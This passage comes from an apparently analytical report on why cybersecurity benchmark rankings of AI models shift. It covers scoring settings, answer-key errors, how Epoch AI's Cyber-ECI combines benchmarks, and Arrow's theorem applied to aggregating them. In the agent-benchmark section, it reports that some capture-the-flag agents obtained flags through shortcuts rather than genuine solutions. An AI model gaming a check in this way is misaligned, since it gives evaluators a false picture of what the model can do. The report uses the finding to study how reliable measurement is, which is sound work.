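ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a model moved and n is the number of models. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.

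| Benchmark | Questions | ρ | Models that moved three places or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | −0.47 | 9 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 0.03 | 7 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 0.42 | 3 |
| SecBench | 661 | 0.50 | 4 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 0.64 | 4 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 0.65 | 4 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 0.71 | 2 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 0.73 | 2 |

Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, cybersecurity models held the first three places under the original settings, but general models held the first five under the standard settings. Someone using the original table might have chosen a specialised model for an advantage that came from the settings.

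Gemma-4 rose on all eight benchmarks, by three to seven places. A model that jumps from ninth to second pushes seven others down a place, which exaggerates the reshuffling. But if we remove Gemma-4 and rerank the other nine, seven of them still move at least three places on some benchmark.

The table also understates how much the released settings can distort a ranking, because its rankings leave out two of the worst failures. GPT-5.4 is the only model that never moved three places, but its published rank change on SecEval is consistent only with a starting score like the repaired 81.4%. With the original 0.3%, it would have risen from last to first, and ρ for SecEval would have been about −0.5. Qwen3.6's starting rank on RedSage-Bench matches its repaired score of 85.9%. With the original 0.0%, it would have risen seven places instead of one.

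Chance probably doesn't explain most of the movement. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. This slightly overstates the certainty, because they held the original ranking fixed and so ignored the uncertainty in it. They also ran each model only once. The scores are least certain for MMLU-CS, where 100 questions leave a margin of up to 7.5 points either way on each score.

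The leading models were less affected. Of the 35 moves of three places or more, 33 involved the eight open-weight models, at least three of which have only about 8 billion parameters. The other two were Sonnet 4.6's rise of five places on MMLU-CS and its fall of five on SecEval. Comparisons of the newest commercial models are likely to show fewer formatting failures than this audit found.

The standard ranking also depends on the researchers' choices about whether to give partial credit and whether to use written answers or probabilities, and they acknowledge that other choices are defensible. They used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, including its own. This seems to have mattered little, since Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models on 22 tasks and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts.

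The answer keys can be wrong too. The researchers flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. An automated check of 998 of them confirmed 238 errors in the keys. That is only 0.5% of all the questions, but this method can't find errors where the models disagree with one another or agree with the key.

### Similar tasks that rank models differently

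CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test models on rating the severity of vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. Kendall's tau between their model rankings is only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attackers. Of the 45 pairs among the 10 models, about 16 are in opposite orders for severity and about 17 for attackers.

Berriche and colleagues mainly blame different scoring conventions. For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage, so higher is better:

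score = 100 × max(0, 1 − error/7.7).

This conversion can mislead someone who sorts both tables the same way, but it doesn't change the order of models with errors below 7.7. Any real disagreement must come from something else, such as different questions or the treatment of unreadable answers. The tau of 0.29 also depends on which scores are used, since the original scores in the audit's appendix give about 0.58, with nine pairs in opposite orders.

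On questions about who carried out an attack, CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group, which raises Llama-3.3's score from 44% to 70%. AthenaBench gives no such credit. Chance also affects the scores, because the two tasks have only 50 and 100 questions. Under the standard settings, seven of the 10 models score between 16% and 22% on AthenaBench's version, each with a standard error of about 4 points. The order of those seven would be unreliable even if both benchmarks used the same rules.

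### How one component can explain 95% of the variation

Another audit result seems to conflict with this reordering. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in the scores, and that pattern explained 95.25% of it. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along the same scale.

The two findings are compatible, because a few large gaps can dominate the variation. Suppose two tasks produce these scores:

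| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 87% |
| B | 88% | 89% |
| C | 60% | 58% |
| D | 40% | 42% |

Models A and B change places between the two tasks, even though the correlation between the tasks is 0.996 and one component explains 99.8% of the variation. Both tasks clearly separate the strong models from the weak ones, but the order of two nearly equal models has almost no effect on the total variation.

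There is also a problem with the 95.25% itself. The researchers describe a table of 23 tasks by 10 models and say they standardised its columns, which would be the models. Standardising sets each column's average to zero, which removes the differences in overall strength between models and leaves mostly the differences in difficulty between tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 beats Primus-Merged on all 22 tasks with percentage scores under the standard settings, by an average of 18 points. But their scores across those tasks have a correlation of about 0.90, because both models do well on multiple-choice questions and badly at extracting attack techniques from reports.

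So the 95.25% probably shows that the same tasks are hard for different models, not that the models rank similarly from task to task. Standardising each task's scores across the models would better test the researchers' conclusion.

Cichoń and Dmitruk provide more direct evidence for it. Across their six sets of function pairs, the broad order of seven models was much more consistent than chance would predict. But only three of the 36 pairs of neighbouring models in the resulting rankings had a statistically clear order.

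### Scoring faults in agent benchmarks

The audit of question sets doesn't show whether agent benchmarks have similar problems. An agent has many turns to recover from a formatting mistake, and a program can often check the result by running it. That removes some of the faults above, but the check can still be wrong.

CyberGym's test compares crashes in the old and fixed versions of a program. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked whether the accepted inputs in one run of GLM-5.3 had triggered the intended bug. In 89 cases, the input had apparently triggered a different bug that was also absent from the fixed version. Another 10 cases lacked enough evidence to tell. If these 99 cases don't count as successes, the model's score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%.

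The check can also be too strict. Another 20 inputs seem to have triggered the intended bug but failed it because the fixed version crashed too. An AI model made many of these judgements, and nobody has independently validated them, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In 110 of these, the description and patch concern a different bug from the one in the reference crash report. GLM-5.3 still passed 70 of the 110, including 28 where it apparently triggered a different bug from the one in the report.

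A correction of 6.6 points is about nine times the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 on CyberGym. If the correction were one point larger for Sol than for Mythos 5, the two models would change places. But the audit covers only one model, so it provides no evidence that the correction differs between models.

Scores based on captured flags have a similar weakness. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined runs by six models on four sets of capture-the-flag tasks and separated genuine solutions from shortcuts. The median share of genuine solutions ranged from 62% on Cybench to 86% on CTFTiny. A model that takes more shortcuts could therefore outrank one that solves more tasks as intended.

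*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) is the most relevant test for agent rankings. EVMBench, from OpenAI and two partners, tests agents on flaws in smart contracts. Peng, Wu and Zhou expanded the evaluation from 14 combinations of model, harness and settings to 26. In five of six comparisons, a model found more flaws with an open-source harness than with its developer's own, by 1.7 to 5 points. Using the open-source harness moved Claude Opus 4.5 from fifth place to third.

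This is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence from the question sets. Five points is only six of the 120 flaws, most combinations ran once, and five wins out of six would not be unusual by chance (p ≈ 0.22). Single runs can be very misleading. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) found that the scores of two identical agents could differ by up to 14.9 points in a network-defence simulator for trained agents that are not language models.

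Larger leads held up better on EVMBench. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most flaws, leading by 10 points, and also came first on 22 newer incidents. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools fell from second on the original tasks to last of eight on the new ones, though it had only 20 graded incidents.

Lee and Brumley found a similar contrast on ExploitBench. The public models gained only one flag, on one bug, when they ran in their developers' own harnesses. When all the models used the same basic harness, the public ones trailed Mythos Preview by 18 flags. A different harness could change the order of two public models with nearly equal scores, but the gain was far too small to overturn Mythos Preview's lead.

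## Combining several benchmarks into one judgement

When benchmarks disagree, an average over many of them depends less on chance than a single score does and leaves less room to quote only the favourable results. But whoever calculates the average has to decide which tests to include, how to handle missing scores and how to combine different scales, and these decisions can determine which model comes first.

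### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

In June 2026, Epoch AI published the Cyber-ECI, which uses about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to place models on a single scale. It is a specialised version of Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers. A high mark on an easy paper may mean less than a middling mark on a hard one, so examiners estimate the students' ability and the papers' difficulty together. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing:

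expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the one with a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on the one with a slope of 0.21. Far above or below a benchmark's difficulty the curve is nearly flat, so the benchmark says little about which model is better.

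This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two tests have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160. Model X takes only the harder test and scores 50%, so its capability is 160. Model Y takes only the easier test and scores 80%. Solving the formula for C gives

C = 140 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 ≈ 154,

so X ranks above Y despite its lower percentage. The comparison relies on other models that took both tests, because only their scores show how much harder one test is.

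The method chooses values that minimise the sum of squared differences between expected and observed scores, leaving missing scores out of the sum rather than filling them in. Scores are often missing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which left about four in five combinations blank.

Ignoring missing scores is better than counting them as zeros, but it is fair only if the scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. If a company publishes only its model's best results, the index will overrate the model. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it in its general index by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The Cyber-ECI is less protected because many of its scores come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports.

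A missing result can also count against a model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, one of AISI's ranges, but the index leaves that result out because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

### Ceilings and weights

Epoch AI also assumed that the highest achievable score was 95% on CyberGym, where some descriptions are too vague, and 65% on ExploitGym, whose designers estimated that 60–70% of the bugs allow a full exploit. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym therefore count as 27% of the achievable tasks instead of 17.5% of all tasks.

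According to Epoch AI, any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results. This is plausible for the scores at the time, which were all below 20%, but the assumed ceiling matters more as scores approach it. If the slope stays the same, a ceiling of 65% widens the formula's inferred capability gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by only about a tenth. It widens the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which have since scored 42.4% and 34.5%, by about half.

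The weight of each source is less obvious. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes the current version, reports 34 added cybersecurity benchmarks, while the June post lists 15 sources. The two numbers agree if each part of a source counts separately: AISI's four levels of puzzles and two ranges, OpenAI's two versions of its puzzle set, and OpenAI's 15 internal ranges. In that case, OpenAI's ranges make up almost half of the entries and could strongly influence the scores of OpenAI's models.

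The sources also count success differently. Most use pass@1, but OpenAI's ranges use pass@16 and its puzzles pass@12. This matters little if every model on a benchmark follows the same rule, because a lenient rule makes the benchmark look easier and the difficulty estimate accounts for this. The estimate can't correct for a rule that favours one model over another on the same benchmark. In June, Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different companies' scores on CyScenarioBench were comparable. But according to a footnote in Anthropic's later table, the companies' scores come from different tasks, so newer scores need to be checked again.

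### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI compared each model with the roughly linear trend in scores since early 2025:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

The intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show which model was further ahead, or that the two were equal. The best evidence would be an interval for the difference between them, which Epoch AI did not publish. Mythos Preview's lead is credible mainly because the model also beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, though both tests are included in the index and so are not independent evidence of the lead.

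The current version of the index calculates its intervals by resampling. The software repeatedly draws from a model's own benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the model's capability each time. The interval contains the middle 90% of these estimates. A model needs only two benchmark results to get a score, and if it has only two, half of the draws would contain the same benchmark twice. Resampling also can't show how the model would have done on tests it never took.

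The main limit on the June result is that most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's jump to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a set of smart contracts. "Seven months ahead in cybersecurity" would therefore be too broad, and Epoch AI limited its claim to exploit development.

By October, the leading scores were higher, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

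| Model | Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 171 |
| Mythos Preview | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 157 |

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the general index. The cyber scores use a comparable scale. A three-point lead, like Mythos Preview's over GPT-5.5, amounts to at most 6 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and at most 16 on one with a slope of 0.21. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

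### How the combining rule can pick the winner

Simpler rules avoid the statistical model but have problems of their own. Suppose models A and B take three tests. A has the higher mean score, while B has the better average rank because it wins two of the three tests. Now add models C and D, which fall between A and B on the first test and below both on the others:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
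|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53.3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 70 | 45 | 35 | 50.0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| C | 85 | 20 | 15 | 40.0 | not included | 3.00 |
| D | 80 | 25 | 10 | 38.3 | not included | 3.33 |

A now leads on average rank too, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. B dropped from second to fourth on the first test, which outweighed its two wins. A company could cause this change unintentionally by entering several versions of one model.

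New entrants do not affect a model's mean score, but the mean treats ten points on one test as equal to ten points on any other. A's lead comes entirely from the first test, where the scores are furthest apart. If only half the tasks on the second and third tests were solvable, it would be reasonable to double those scores. A would then have 90, 80 and 60, and B would have 70, 90 and 70, with equal means. If slightly fewer than half the tasks were solvable, and the scores were scaled to match, B would have the higher mean.

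A third option is to compare the models in pairs, counting each test as one vote. B beats each of the other three models on two of the three tests, so it wins, and adding C and D can't reverse its win over A. But this method doesn't always produce a ranking. If three tests rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

These difficulties have no complete solution. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for merging rankings can meet a few modest conditions in every case. In terms of benchmarks, the conditions are that:

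- the rule always produces a consistent ranking;
- if every test puts one model above another, the combined ranking does too;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two;
- no single test decides everything.

Average rank violates the third condition, and pairwise voting violates the first. The theorem does not apply to the mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. For the same reason, the mean needs scores on comparable scales.

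*Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes how Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to benchmarks that combine many tasks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tests rank models alike, the combined ranking is stable, but the extra tests add little. More varied tests add more information but make the combined ranking more sensitive to changes that should be irrelevant, such as C and D above.

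*Beyond Arrow* looks for cases where the conflict disappears. In one such case, the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks a single point highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. If a majority of an odd number of such metrics decides each pair of models, the results never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper checks how often three metrics meet this condition across 57 subjects of the general-knowledge test MMLU. Cybersecurity tests may not meet it.

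### How stable rankings are in practice

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) summarises work by Perlitz and colleagues, who found that agreement between two benchmarks varies with which models are compared, how many there are, and whether one looks at the whole ranking or only the top. Suppose two benchmarks rank ten models identically except that the top two are swapped, so they disagree on which model is best. Kendall's tau is 0.96 for all ten models, because 44 of the 45 pairs are in the same order, but only 0.33 for the top three.

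According to the same summary, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that safety tests meant to measure the same concept often agree only weakly. When the researchers compared their own software with an established evaluation system, the broad results often matched, but the verdicts on individual answers differed enough to affect average scores.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, November 2026) examined which ranks move most. It took five benchmarks of how readily models give harmful answers, separated the prompts from the scoring methods, and tested 13 open models on every combination of the two. It left one scoring method out of the rankings because that method marked nearly every answer as unsafe.

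The models at either extreme changed rank little. The safest model stayed between 11th and 13th place, and two models altered to stop refusing stayed among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between about 6 and 10 moved much more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with at most 0.8 for the six most stable models. One of the seven, trained further for finance, ranged over nine positions.

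This is partly because a model in last place can only move up, while one in the middle can move either way. The altered models also behaved very differently from the rest, and a large gap in scores makes a rank more stable anywhere in the ranking. The leading models on cybersecurity tests are often within a point or two of each other, so first place can be as unstable as seventh place was in this study.

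### Booz Allen's revised index

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index uses the simplest rule, an average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in compiled software, and the other measures how far it gets through an intrusion. In the original September ranking, Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, which gave it 80 points and first place.

That ranking is out of date. In September, Booz Allen added results to its report that replaced some of the original ones, and on 28 October Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index from 18 models to 30. Claude Opus 5 now ranks first, having taken full control of the test network in every attempt, and GPT-6.1 Sol ranks fourth. The firm keeps its earlier results available, so anyone who quotes Mythos's first place should give the date of the list.

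Opus 5's first place in Booz Allen's index is less surprising given that the index covers its strengths (finding flaws and getting through a network) and has no separate score for its weakness (building exploits from memory bugs). Epoch AI's index consists mostly of exploit tests, so it could well reverse the order of the two models. Combining benchmarks doesn't stop models from changing places if the indexes cover different skills.

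The average also mixes skill with willingness. Booz Allen marks which models refused to carry out attacks without special authorisation. If a refusal scores zero, a model that scores 80 for finding vulnerabilities but refuses to carry out attacks would average 40, the same as a model that scores 40 on both. The first model would be more useful to a defender who wants help finding bugs, because it scores twice as high on that task. The low average may be appropriate for someone worried about what an attacker could do with the model as sold.

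Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* notes that the firm released the report alongside an addition to its line of AI security products, and claimed that its countermeasures cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in testing. This is a reason to be careful with the firm's statements about the size of the threat. There is less reason to doubt its ranking of the models, since Booz Allen doesn't obviously gain from putting one developer's model above another's.

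### The case for one index and the case for a profile

The best argument for a single index is that it can predict a measure outside the index. Ho and colleagues' index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but their figures are less reliable because each was based on at most 13 models.

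An index also works over longer periods than any one test. Old models score zero on new benchmarks and new models approach 100% on old ones, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks can connect them. That makes it possible to notice a sudden jump, which was the purpose of the June analysis. (The Cyber-ECI can't show whether progress is faster in cybersecurity than in mathematics, because Epoch AI scales its specialised indexes to rise at the same overall pace.)

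The argument for a profile, a set of separate scores, is that models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities. In their data, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models showed the reverse.

How much an index misses depends on the tests. Berriche and colleagues found that one component explained 95% of the variation in their security question sets, although that figure probably reflects task difficulty more than model strength. For agent tests, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that one component explained 67% of the variation across benchmarks and only 32% across individual tasks. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but some could clearly reflect real differences in skill. CyberGym's ranking was also the hardest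 to reproduce from a few selected tasks, so including a short version of it in an index would be risky.

Averaging scores for different skills loses detail and can also make the overall ranking misleading. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared an average of nine existing safety tests with new prompts that tested whether models refuse harmful requests. Across 24 models, the two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016. Seven of the nine tests measured refusal, while the other two measured harmful language in the output. Dropping those two raised tau to 0.67.

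Models with the same score on a cybersecurity index can still differ on individual tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 171 points on the Cyber-ECI in October, but in Google's table Astra leads by 8 points on ExploitGym and by only 1 on patching. A buyer therefore has some reason to prefer Astra for building exploits for authorised testing, but almost no reason to prefer it for patching.

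An index is better for following progress over time or spotting an unusually strong model, and a profile is better for choosing between models. A few indexes for separate skills would be a good compromise. Epoch AI already compares Claude models on separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Cybersecurity could have separate indexes for finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, although there are still too few public tests of finding flaws to support an index for that skill. Daws (2026), *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models*, describes the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, which at least covers defensive work separately. The index's name is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's, so anyone who quotes a "cyber index" should specify which one.

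### How to read a claim about rank

A reader can check most claims about the best model in six steps:

1. Name the decision that the ranking should inform.
2. Keep only the tests that bear on that decision.
3. Compare scores produced under one protocol.
4. Check the uncertainty of each gap, and how close the scores are to the practical ceiling.
5. Look for blank cells and missing models.
6. Report tiers and gaps instead of places.

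It helps to do the first two steps before looking at the scores. People who see the scores first can easily find reasons to keep the tests their preferred model won.

In July 2026, OpenAI's president claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was the state of the art in cyber. "Cyber" is too broad to check, so suppose a risk assessor wanted to know which model was best at turning known bugs into exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test this directly. CyberGym requires only a crash, so it doesn't test this directly, and its leading scores were already near the ceiling.

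Sol's most impressive result, 33.7% on ExploitGym, came from six-hour runs, so a comparison under matched protocols has to exclude it. In two-hour runs, Sol still led Mythos Preview by about 7 points, although the set-ups differed in other ways. On ExploitBench, Sol trailed Mythos Preview by too little to rank the two, and Mythos 5's larger lead may come from a different set of runs.

Missing results are another problem. OpenAI's July table had no ExploitGym score for either Mythos model and left out GPT-5.5-Cyber altogether, so readers could not conclude from it that Sol was first.

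The tiers are clearer than the places. On ExploitBench, Sol and the two Mythos models scored between 73.5% and 78%, while GPT-5.5 had 47.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 had 40%. No plausible error in the test would move Sol into the lower group. The evidence supports this sentence:

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with reduced safeguards, was among the strongest models at building exploits for known vulnerabilities. It was in the same tier as Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, but the published results did not establish that it was the best.

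The date is essential because by September OpenAI had a clearly stronger model in GPT-6 Astra. The sentence would also have to change for a different decision. A company that could buy only generally available models in July could have ignored the Mythos models and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Sol would then have had a good claim to first place on ExploitBench. It would still have needed to find out how much of the work Sol's normal safeguards would allow.
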